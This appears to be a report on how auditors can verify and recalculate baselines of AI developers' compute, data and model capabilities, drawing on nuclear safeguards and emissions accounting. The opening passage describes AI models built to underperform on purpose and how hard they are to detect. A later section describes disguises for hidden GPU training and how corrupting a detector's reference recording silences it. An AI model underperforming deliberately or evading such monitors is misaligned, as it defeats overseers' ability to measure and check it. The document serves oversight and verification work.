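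The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test in 2025, in which one team built models that underperformed on purpose and another tried to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Further training on only one correct example of the task consistently restored the underperforming models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the normal models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

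That false alarm matters less in a growth audit than in an investigation of cheating, because the auditor mainly needs to know each model's full ability, whatever the reason for its first score. The auditor can give the opening and closing models the same further training, test both again, and use the higher scores. This requires permission to train copies of the developer's models, which is much deeper access than most outside evaluators get.

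## How do auditors look for holdings nobody reported?

Auditors need evidence from outside a developer's declaration, because checking the declaration more thoroughly can't show that it is complete. They also need some idea of how often each search would find an unlisted site. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer left a large site off its list. Counting every chip at every listed site leaves that chance at 10%, because the count would be the same whether or not the other site exists. If the auditor then runs a search that would find such a site 60% of the time, and it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%.

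A developer can leave out a holding without meaning to deceive. Its finance team may have booked a rented cluster as a software subscription, so the person compiling the list never heard of it. The developer and the auditor may disagree about what the audit covers, such as whether it includes chips that a cloud partner uses to run the developer's models. Or the developer may have hidden the holding on purpose. Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that mistakes in states' reports are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up (IAEA, 1993).

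Most of the practical evidence on searching for unreported holdings comes from nuclear safeguards. Baker finds that the original inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger system, though an undiscovered failure wouldn't be in the record.

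### North Korea's plutonium and its waste

North Korea's initial declaration, submitted in May 1992, listed a small amount of plutonium that the government said it had separated from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors could measure that plutonium, so a check of only the listed items might have found nothing wrong.

Inspectors also took samples of the waste from the separation process. The composition of both materials depends on the history of the fuel, so plutonium and waste from the same operation should match. By July 1992 the inspectors could see that the samples didn't, and Blix compared them to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared and waste it hadn't shown the inspectors. The analysis also suggested several separation operations instead of one.

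The inspectors couldn't tell from the samples whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. They needed operating records and access to the missing waste to find out. The waste was also easier to look for than the plutonium, because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes the search for that waste. Officials briefly visited two suspect sites in September 1992 and ruled out one as unrelated to nuclear work. At the other they saw a one-storey building under military control, but satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a floor below ground. The agency asked to return and take samples there, and to visit another apparent waste site that satellites had photographed.

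North Korea refused because the sites were military and because the IAEA was using information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it couldn't ignore the pictures. In February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection, its first such request for an undeclared site. North Korea refused again, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in non-compliance and declared that the agency couldn't verify that no material had gone to weapons. The board gave no figure for the missing plutonium. Years later, the agency reported that it still couldn't verify the 1992 declaration, although its inspectors had been in the country continuously since 1994.

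An auditor can similarly compare an AI developer's model with the chips the developer declared. Suppose a developer lists 20,000 H100s and says it used them for 90 days to train a model with 400 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens. That takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so each chip would have had to sustain 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 78% of its peak speed even for 8-bit numbers. At a more realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would have needed about 77,000 chips. The auditor would know that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the error was in the number of chips, the length of the run or the description of the model.

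### South Africa's operating records

South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the country's inventory was complete. The main difficulty was verifying past production at a pilot plant that had made highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, from 1978 to 1989. Its operators had since partly dismantled the plant.

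The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains how a team reconstructed what a South African enrichment plant had made. South Africa first offered only the plant's operating records, which the team considered insufficient. It then added accounting records, electricity consumption since 1980, records from a second enrichment plant, and records of past movements of nuclear material, including imports. The team checked randomly chosen records for consistency and examined in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. If the plant had made much more uranium than South Africa declared, the extra production should have shown up in several of these records.

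The team was lucky that the records existed. Safeguards agreements require states to keep them for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. According to inspectors' recollections published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, the agency asked the FBI and other organisations around the world to date some of the papers, and they all got the same result. An AI developer that routinely deletes its job logs after a few months would leave an auditor much less to work with.

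The uranium accounts didn't balance. The team thought the plant's own accounting might be the cause, because managers had put little value on depleted uranium and had measured it without formal controls. The other records were consistent with the declared production, and in September 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team later examined many thousands of records and reduced the discrepancy to a level that normal uncertainties could explain.

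Between those two reports, in March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. In 1992 the team had visited the desert site where South Africa had prepared two shafts for a nuclear test. The team reported a building, a concrete ramp and no evidence of testing, but didn't mention the shafts.

The declaration may still have been complete. The weapons programme had returned the last of its highly enriched uranium to the civilian authority ten days before the agreement took effect, and the later audit found that all of it was under safeguards by then. The 1992 finding about material therefore held up, even though the team had reported nothing about the weapons programme. An AI baseline could likewise be complete on the cut-off date but omit most of the developer's earlier work. An auditor who wants to know the earlier growth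 rate needs the older records.

North Korea let inspectors take samples but kept them away from the places that might have explained the results. South Africa, by contrast, let them visit every place they asked to see and opened its archives, though it withheld shipping documents that would have identified some uranium suppliers. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos write that the work required extensive cooperation on access to closed plants and operating archives. Without that cooperation, the team might have found the same discrepancy but been unable to tell whether it came from bad bookkeeping or missing uranium.

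### What sellers' totals can show

Auditors can look for unreported chips by subtracting what owners have declared from what a manufacturer has sold. The remainder should be what nobody reported, but a small error in the sales total can hide a very large holding. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's sales up to the end of 2025 at more than 13 million H100 equivalents (H100e). A 5% error in that total is 650,000 H100e, which is 37% of Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's fleet. To notice a missing holding of 100,000 H100e, the auditor would need a total accurate to within 0.8%.

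A manufacturer's sales ledger would be much more accurate than an outside estimate. But every owner in the world would also have to declare its chips, and some chips will have broken, changed hands or stayed in a warehouse. Even if some chips were truly unaccounted for, the ledger wouldn't show which developer has them. Nvidia evidently knows something about who uses its chips, because its annual report mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, but the report doesn't give the amount.

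The comparison works better for a single cloud company. If a manufacturer shipped the company 400,000 chips and the company's records assign 385,000 to customers, its own use or storage, the auditor has 15,000 to ask about. A 1% error in the shipment count would explain only 4,000 of them.

Totals can also set an upper limit on a developer's holdings. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, so no developer could have been using more. Epoch AI used this figure to check its estimate for Anthropic. If half of the 1.4 GW that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic powered Trainium2 chips, Anthropic had about 58% of them, which is plausible for Amazon's largest outside customer. A result above 100% would have shown that one of the assumptions was wrong.

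Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction and checking their owners and locations on the way. This would make it harder to assemble a large unreported cluster, and the auditor wouldn't have to rely on a worldwide total. Chips already in use are a problem for this method because someone would have to trace them retrospectively.

### Rented chips, related companies and payments

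The auditor should ask each cloud company for every account, reservation and contract connected with the developer, not just for confirmation of the figure on the developer's list. A company asked whether it reserved 20,000 chips for the developer may correctly answer yes and never mention another 5,000 under a different contract. The same request should go to cloud companies that aren't on the list, and it needs to name the developer's subsidiaries, joint ventures and main contractors. False alarms should be few, and most would come from double counting or disputes over the boundary.

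Leases and payments can reveal compute that the cloud companies' replies miss, such as chips rented through a reseller. At $2 per H100e-hour, 10,000 H100e cost about $175 million a year, which is hard to overlook in most companies' accounts. For Anthropic, it would have been less than 1% of annual compute spending at the mid-2026 rate. The auditor could look for suppliers that were paid but don't match any listed site, and for companies that share the developer's owners, directors or addresses. Many of these leads will turn out to be offices or ordinary software. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger methods because someone could forge the documents, but they think forgery is harder when employees have a safe way to report it.

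### Buildings, electricity and suppliers

Large clusters are hard to hide. By Epoch AI's figures, 100,000 H100s need about 145 megawatts for the computing equipment alone, so a site that size needs a major grid connection, building permits and a lot of cooling. Utilities, local authorities and equipment suppliers keep records of these, and satellites can photograph the site, including in infrared.

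However, most large users of electricity aren't hidden AI clusters. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 large sites, of which five contain unreported AI chips. If the screening flags 90% of those five and only 5% of the others, it will flag about 50 ordinary sites and four or five that contain the chips. The auditor would then need to check each flagged site through suppliers' records or a visit.

Even when an auditor is sure that a building is full of AI chips, they may not know who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic may share with others, has about 200,000 H100e. That is about a sixth of Epoch's estimate for Anthropic's whole fleet.

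A site visit is the best way to confirm or dismiss a lead, but the auditor needs a lead and permission to enter. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check a building's layout during and after construction. They classify satellite images, suppliers' information and inspections of suspect sites as supplementary methods that can't be relied on alone.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees may know about unreported chips, data or models that leave no trace outside the company. Developing a frontier model involves many employees. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts mostly exclude the people who build and maintain the data centres.

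The chance that someone reports an omission depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 300 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If only 20 know, the chance is 18%. Colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their decisions aren't independent, and the chance for a large group may be lower than this calculation suggests.

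Baker and colleagues recommend showing employees some of their employer's claims in confidence, so that they can recognise false ones. Employees would also meet the inspectors regularly in person, and could receive rewards for anonymous reports. An auditor might also learn of an omission from inconsistent interview answers, even if nobody intended to reveal it. Reports and interviews can both produce false alarms when someone misunderstands a project or has a grudge, so auditors should search for records before making a finding. Both methods could also become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people know what a company is doing.

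Sometimes new leaders disclose what their predecessors did not report. In 1992 the IAEA confirmed that Romania had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 without declaring it. The agency investigated because Romania's new government had volunteered information about the experiment. A new chief executive might similarly want to correct a predecessor's baseline, and auditors should make that easy.

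### Which searches are worth doing?

The ratings below are judgements based on how each search works, not measured error rates.

| Search | What it could find | False alarms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' totals | Very large holdings missing somewhere in the world | Many | Can't identify the user |
| Open questions to cloud companies | Rented chips | Few | Covers only the companies that reply |
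| Related companies, leases and payments | Chips held under other names | Some | A large cluster can be a small part of total spending |
| Power and construction records | Large sites | Many | Electricity has many other uses |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and cooling equipment | Many | Can't show who uses the chips |
| Suppliers' records | New or expanding data centres | Some | Ordinary data centres buy similar parts |
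| Site visits | Whether a particular lead is real | Few | Need a lead and permission |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any kind of omission | Some | Depend on how many people know |

Cloud companies, leases and payments are probably the best starting point for an audit of one company, because they give few false alarms and connect chips to a particular user. Satellites and power records seem more useful to governments that have to search a whole country. Governments also have intelligence agencies, whose tips the IAEA has often relied on to find undeclared sites.

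A strong search in one area doesn't make up for a weak one elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer determined to cheat would do so where detection is least likely. If auditors would detect 95% of unreported work at known data centres but only 30% of unreported data centres, their chance of catching that developer is closer to 30%.

### Training spread over many small sites

Developers can increasingly train models across several smaller clusters instead of one large one. At a single site, 100,000 H100s need 145 megawatts, but spread across 100 sites they need only about 1.5 megawatts at each. Satellite images and power records are much less useful for finding sites that small, because many ordinary buildings draw as much power. Visiting every possible site would be impractical.

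A reporting threshold of 1,000 chips per site would miss 90,000 chips spread across 100 sites with 900 each. The rule should therefore depend on the total number of chips a developer controls. Baker and colleagues define a large cluster this way, counting chips in many places as one cluster if a single organisation controls them.

Payments, contracts and job logs work better here, because the developer still has to pay for all the sites and coordinate the work. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and tracing chips from the factory could also still work. Tracing AI chips would fail if developers could train frontier models on thousands of consumer devices, but such a network would probably involve many people, any of whom might report it.

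### Unreported datasets and unreleased models

Datasets and models take up so little space that most of these physical searches can't find them. The 20-trillion-token text collection in the earlier example takes up 80 terabytes, which fits on four large hard drives. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. So the auditor has to look for traces in the developer's own systems instead.

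| Record | Sign of an unreported dataset | Sign of an unreported model |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Files that match no listed dataset | Saved parameters that match no listed model |
| Payments | A licence, purchase or team of hired writers with no matching data | Usually only the cost of compute |
| Access logs | Staff or programs opening an unlisted collection | Staff copying or loading an unlisted model |
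| Workload logs | A training job that reads unlisted files | A large training run with no listed result, or requests to an unlisted model |

Workload logs are probably the best evidence of unreported models, because training a frontier model from scratch takes so much computation that few runs are possible. A developer with 100,000 H100e, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. That is enough for at most about 126 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the auditor could ask what every run above that size produced. With a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, there could be 12,600 runs, and the auditor would have to check a sample.

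Many large training runs fail or are only experiments, so there is often an innocent explanation for a run that matches no listed model. Heavy use is stronger evidence that a model should have been listed. If staff sent millions of requests last month to an unlisted model, the developer has a working model that the capability baseline left out.

This method can miss a model that the developer made by training an existing one a little further, because that may take very little computation. The auditor could require the developer to list all versions that staff use regularly, however little computation they took to make. Unused data is even harder to find, because a dataset that no job has read leaves only storage records and perhaps a payment. Neither would show a free download kept on a separate drive.

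The search for data and models also depends on the search for chips. If a developer left a cluster off its list, the auditor won't have that cluster's logs and will miss any models trained there. The auditor therefore shouldn't be confident that the list of models is complete without first being confident in the list of chips.

### What to do when an omission turns up

The auditor first needs to know whether the holding existed at the cut-off date. Suppose a baseline lists 100,000 H100e and a count a year later finds 150,000. The auditor then discovers a rented site with another 20,000, and the lease and the cloud company's bills show that the developer had all 20,000 at the time of both the baseline and the later count.

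| Treatment of the omitted site | Opening stock | Closing stock | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 100,000 | 150,000 | 50% |
| Counted as an addition | 100,000 | 170,000 | 70% |
| Added at both dates | 120,000 | 170,000 | 42% |

The correct growth figure is 42%, because the chips were at the site by the cut-off date. Counting the site as an addition would treat the auditor's discovery as growth by the developer. If the chips had arrived after the cut-off date, the correct figure would be 70%. If no record shows whether they arrived before or after it, the auditor should report that growth was between 42% and 70%.

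Under a 50% growth limit, the developer would pass if the chips were old and fail if they were new, so the auditor shouldn't rely on the developer's word for how old they are.

The audit report also needs a separate entry for the omission, giving its size, how the auditor found it, the evidence for its date and the developer's explanation. In this example, the original declaration left out a sixth of the opening stock, and if the auditor just corrected the figures, the only visible consequence for the developer would be a lower growth rate. A developer that reports its own honest mistake should be treated more leniently than one that conceals holdings, partly to encourage others to come forward.

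If the auditor finds an omitted dataset, they should add to the opening stock only the text it didn't already contain. If they find an omitted model and the developer kept a copy, they have to test that model under the original conditions and correct the opening score if it did better than the listed models.

Auditors can also use the unreported sites they find to estimate how many remain hidden. Suppose one search finds eight unreported sites and an independent search finds six, with four sites in both. The second search found four of the first search's eight, so it seems to detect about half of all unreported sites. If its six finds are about half, the total is about 12. The two searches found ten different sites between them, so about two remain hidden. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and it will be too low if some sites are hard for both searches to find.

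Often the auditor will find only an inconsistency, as the IAEA did in North Korea. Baker and colleagues suggest responding with increasingly burdensome steps, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. If those don't resolve it, the inspectors could demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause at the site, or partial penalties. If a developer refuses access at any stage, the auditor can report the refusal and that the baseline's completeness remains unverified, but the refusal doesn't show that the developer has unreported chips.

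## When does a baseline stop being valid, and how is it reset?

A baseline can stop being a fair starting point for measuring growth, but not just because it is old. A correct list of what a developer had on 31 December 2026 will still be correct in ten years. The remedy depends on why the baseline is no longer fair.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The world moved on | Better algorithms let the same chips train stronger models | Keep the baseline and measure the new factor separately |
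| The boundary changed | The developer buys a company that already had chips | Recalculate the old baseline for the new boundary |
| The measuring method changed | An evaluator replaces some of its test tasks | Repeat the opening measurement with the new method, or start a new baseline and link it to the old one |
| The baseline was wrong from the start | The original list left out a site | Correct the old baseline |

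An auditor needs a new baseline only when the method has changed and nobody can redo the original measurement with the new method. The auditor can recalculate a chip total from the original list even after the chips are gone, but can't retest a model that the developer has deleted.

### When the same chips do more

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. Published estimates of this gain mostly range from about 3 to 6 times a year, and some are higher. The table below applies rates of 3 and 6 to a fleet that stays at 100,000 H100e. It shows how many H100e the developer would have needed to get the same results with its original algorithms.

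| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| 6 times | 600,000 | 3.6 million |

The estimates differ partly because some cover only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, while others include later training and better data. Some algorithms may also save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, in which case no single rate would suit every developer.

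Developers now make large gains in ways other than improving pre-training algorithms, and a yearly rate based on past progress in pre-training would miss these gains. Epoch AI points out that policymakers could update compute thresholds from time to time if pre-training algorithms were the only thing improving. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, which took about a fifth as much computation as the model's pre-training. DistilBERT, an early small language model, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities by learning to imitate it, with 3% of the computation.

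It seems better to leave the chip baseline unchanged and report algorithmic gains separately than to cap "effective compute", the chip stock multiplied by the algorithmic gain. Under a fourfold annual cap on effective compute, a developer that bought no chips would pass if the regulator estimated the year's algorithmic gain as threefold and fail if it estimated sixfold.

An auditor could also measure one developer's gain in compute efficiency. If the developer needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain test score in December and 2 × 10²⁴ a year later, its gain on that test was fivefold. Measuring the gain with smaller training runs would be cheaper, but the result might be different.

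A baseline stays valid when chips are retired, because the roll-forward counts them as removals, but it becomes harder to check. After five or six years most of the original chips may be gone, and an auditor who doubts the opening count couldn't inspect them. The first audit's serial numbers, photographs and supplier confirmations therefore have to be kept after the chips are retired.

A new number format can raise a developer's measured compute even when its stock of chips hasn't grown. Suppose a developer has 60,000 H100s and 16,000 newer chips, which count as 2.5 H100e each because of their speed with 8-bit numbers. The total is 100,000 H100e. The developer then starts training with 4-bit numbers, which the newer chips process twice as fast as 8-bit ones and the H100s don't support. If the auditor raised the newer chips' ratio to 5, the total would rise to 140,000 H100e. The fleet may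 well get more work done, but the developer hasn't added any chips, so the auditor has to apply the new ratio to the opening total too.

### When chips change hands

Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions have a similar problem when they buy and sell factories. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main set of rules for such reports, a company chooses a base year and compares later emissions with it. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* gives three reasons to recalculate the base year, which apply only if the effect is significant:

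- Existing operations move from one company to another, through a merger, a sale or outsourcing.
- The calculation method or the data improve.
- Someone finds a significant error, or several small ones that add up to a significant one.

Ordinary growth is not a reason to reset a baseline. If a company builds a factory, its emissions rise and its baseline stays the same. If it buys a factory that was already running, the purchase itself causes no new emissions, so the company adds the factory's base-year emissions to its own baseline.

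Applying this rule to chips can hide a large change in one developer's power. Suppose developer A starts with 100,000 H100e and developer B with 50,000. A buys B, and a year after the baseline, A has 180,000. A has grown 20% from the recalculated baseline of 150,000, but 80% from its original baseline of 100,000.

The 20% figure is right for measuring how fast the two companies together added chips. But A can now use 80% more compute for a single training run than before. A limit on what one developer can do should use the 80% figure, because otherwise developers could get around it by buying each other. The comparison with emissions fails here because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, while the same chips can train a more powerful model when one developer controls them all.

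The auditor has to make the same choice when one developer transfers a lease to another. If B transfers a lease on 30,000 H100e to A, and A's auditor adds them to A's opening stock, B's auditor has to subtract them from B's opening stock. Otherwise both baselines include the same chips, and B's growth looks too low. The cloud company that owns the chips can confirm to both auditors when the transfer happened.

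### When the test changes

In January 2026 METR changed the tasks it uses to measure an AI model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Many of the tasks it changed or removed had been confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model was the same.

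| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones. Dividing Opus 4.5's horizon on the new tasks by GPT-5's on the old tasks gives 2.3, which is higher than either ratio. An auditor must not calculate growth this way, because the result combines the change of tasks with the difference between the models.

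Progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 looks faster on the new tasks, with growth of about 91 times, compared with 54 times on the old ones. METR thinks the two sets probably differ somewhat in difficulty and so reflect slightly different trends. Most of the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. For example, Opus 4.5's 95% confidence interval on the new tasks runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

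METR had also switched testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, so the switch doesn't explain the rise to 320.

Measurements of the same model with both methods let an auditor link the two series:

total growth = (old series at the link ÷ old series at the start) × (new series at the end ÷ new series at the link)

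Suppose a developer's best model has a horizon of 60 minutes at the start, and a later model reaches 120 on the same tasks. The evaluator then changes the tasks, and the same model reaches 150 on the new ones. A year later, the best model reaches 450 on the new tasks. Growth is 120/60 × 450/150 = 6 times, whereas dividing 450 by 60 would give 7.5.

This calculation assumes that the link model is typical, which METR's results give some reason to doubt. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new tasks and Opus 4.5's only 11% longer, so the choice of link model can change the result by about 40%. Using several models is safer but still leaves some uncertainty. For example, METR measured Claude Opus 4.1 only on the old tasks, at 114 minutes. Scaling that figure by the change for each of the five most recent models with both measurements gives estimates from 122 to 177 minutes on the new tasks.

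Evaluators should measure the link models before the old method or the old models disappear. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. For its long-term trend, it therefore combined the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones. The doubling time for that trend is still 196 days, but for the period since 2023 it is 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 on the old ones.

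The choice of period can affect an estimated growth rate more than a change of tasks does. For models since 2024, METR's estimated doubling time was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR now estimates much faster AI progress, and compares this with the old doubling time of seven months. About four-fifths of the difference between seven months and 89 days comes from looking at a later period.

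Tests can also become too easy to measure further growth. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new set of tasks as already nearly saturated, and METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's next set will need longer tasks, but also enough shorter ones to measure some of the same models as the current set, so that results from the two sets can be reliably linked.

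*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, is part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics questions. Tier 4, the hardest tier, now has 43 problems, down from 50 at its launch in July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The models clearly improved a great deal, but the difference of more than 92 points doesn't measure growth on one test. If, say, 10 of 50 answer keys had been wrong, a perfect model would have scored 80% before the repair and 100% after it. To compare the models fairly, an auditor would have to rescore the older models' saved answers or rerun those models on the corrected problems.

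### When the original figure was wrong

METR's next revision, on 3 March 2026, corrected a mistake. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the earlier calculation contained an unnecessary term that made each model's success rate fall too gradually as tasks got longer, which made the 50% time horizon too long for strong models. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

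An auditor has to apply such a correction at both dates. Suppose the best model's horizon was 100 minutes at the start and 400 at the end, and the correction lowers them by 5% and 20%. The corrected horizons are 95 and 320 minutes, so the horizon grew by a factor of 3.4 instead of 4. Correcting only the later figure would give 3.2.

A different calculation can change a result without correcting a mistake. With METR's corrected method, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, but leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR considers both choices reasonable. If a developer could switch to the second after seeing the results, it could report a 40% shorter horizon even though no one had found a mistake. The auditor and the developer should therefore choose the tasks and the calculation before the first test.

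A developer can also cause mistakes by deliberately corrupting the baseline. The closest experiment so far involves a different kind of baseline, a recording of how a chip behaves while it does permitted work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether an inspector could use such a recording to detect hidden training. A working detector could support the GPU-hour accounts, which need independent evidence that supposedly idle chips are idle.

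Kimpson clamped a sensor around one of the power supply lines of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. In other recordings, the chip trained the model openly or with one of five disguises:

- alternating training with inference
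- running both at once as separate programs
- varying the timing of the training steps
- padding the training
- lowering the chip's power limit

The detector learned only from the declared work. It divided the recording into five-second windows and scored how unusual each one was. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in separate recordings of declared work scored above it. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

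With a complete reference recording, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained disguised training. On a separate test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, usually within about 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The results were very different when Kimpson changed the reference:

| Reference recording | Hidden training | Declared work |
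|---|---|---|
| Complete | Caught all 188 episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Generating text only | The alarm was already on when 164 of the 188 episodes began | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Idle time used to set the threshold, but not to train the detector | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms |
| Training mixed into about 5% of the threshold recordings | Missed all of one disguised run | Fewer windows flagged than before |

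An incomplete reference can therefore fail with or without the inspector noticing. Inspectors should worry most about the last row, where just 18 windows (90 seconds) of training in the reference stopped the detector from flagging a run in which training and inference shared the chip. An operator who slipped that much training into the reference recording could later hide the same kind of training without causing any alarms.

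Inspectors can test for a silent failure by running training themselves and checking that the detector flags it. This test would have exposed the problem when idle time was missing from what the detector learned, because the detector then flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. The test would have missed the 90 seconds of training, because the detector still flagged more than 99.66% of undisguised training. Inspectors therefore need to test with training that is disguised in ways a cheat might use.

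Reference recordings also became less reliable within days. In a separate check, a reference made from a few minutes of recording on one day flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions, under conditions in which the operator can't train.

The experiment shows that the method can work on one chip with a known list of jobs, but not that it would work in a data centre, where thousands of chips train one model together and serve many others under changing loads. If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 11,000 an hour. The real rate could be much higher for busy chips, because the test day included less than half an hour of declared text generation. Kimpson also didn't test an operator who adapts to the detector, or the disguise that had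 most reduced detection in earlier studies. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be ordinary non-AI work.

### A recalculation rule for AI

Nobody has yet adopted a rule for recalculating an AI developer's baseline. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol supplies much of what such a rule would need, but its own rules are changing. GHG Protocol's *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026) confirms that the 2004 edition is the latest published version, and the Society for Corporate Governance (2026) reports that a public consultation on its replacement is expected in the second quarter of 2027.

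The same three triggers would work well for AI developers. An auditor would recalculate the baseline after a transfer of existing chips, a change of method or the discovery of an error, but never merely because the developer had grown. After a transfer, the auditor would also report growth from the original baseline, for the reason given earlier.

The rule also needs a size threshold, so that auditors don't reopen the baseline for every small error. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol currently lets each company set its own, and a verifier checks that the company follows it. Some programmes that use the Protocol are stricter. A leading programme for climate targets requires a threshold of 5% or less, while California's former climate registry used 10%, according to Open Risk Manual's *Base Year GHG Emissions*. An AI developer under a growth limit has too much to gain from choosing its own threshold,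 so the regulator should set it in advance.

A threshold of 5% seems a sensible start for chips, but it can leave a noticeable error in the growth figure. If a developer reports growth of 50% and its opening stock was wrong by 5%, the true figure could be from 43% to 58%. The auditor should therefore make even a correction below the threshold if it would move the developer across the limit.

Small changes should be added together, as they are under the Protocol. Otherwise, a developer could split a 12% transfer into six transfers of 2%. The rule also has to cover corrections that lower the baseline as well as those that raise it, because a developer under a growth limit will readily report chips it forgot to list, but not listed chips that never existed.

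Sometimes the records needed to recalculate a baseline no longer exist. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group Full TWG Meeting #5* (2026) contains a draft procedure for this. The company first looks for records of what it did in the base year, and if there are none, it makes a reasonable estimate from other data. If it can't do that, it considers choosing a new base year when the change is particularly large, and otherwise discloses that it hasn't recalculated. If an AI developer bought a company that had kept no list of its chips, the auditor could similarly look for old cloud bills first, and then estimate from power use or spending.

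The auditor should publish both the original and the recalculated figures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does something similar, with the old and new series available side by side and a dated list of changes. For a developer, the record might look like this:

| Version | Opening H100e | H100e a year later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 150,000 | 50% |
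| With an omitted site added at both dates | 108,000 | 158,000 | 46% |
| With an acquired company also added at both dates | 128,000 | 180,000 | 41% |

The last row alone doesn't show that the developer left out a site, or that the compute it controlled grew by 67%, from 108,000 to 180,000.

Publishing every version takes work, and companies may resist. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a March poll on requiring companies to compare updated values with the original ones. Ten of the 14 members supported the requirement, six of them with minor edits, and three opposed it. Opponents objected to the extra burden or wanted a recommendation instead. The burden should be lighter for AI, since only a few developers would have to comply.

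### Fixed or rolling?

A fixed baseline keeps its original date, while a rolling baseline moves forward, usually every year. Suppose developers may grow by 30% a year, and one of them doubles its stock in the first year and then slows down:

| Year | Stock, H100e | Growth since last year | Growth since the start | Most allowed from the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | | | |
| 1 | 200,000 | 100% | 100% | 130,000 |
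| 2 | 240,000 | 20% | 140% | 169,000 |
| 3 | 288,000 | 20% | 188% | 219,700 |

With a rolling baseline, the developer breaks the limit once and then passes every year, although it keeps the extra chips. By the third year it still has 31% more chips than the limit should have allowed. With a fixed baseline, it fails every year until it slows down enough or gives up some chips.

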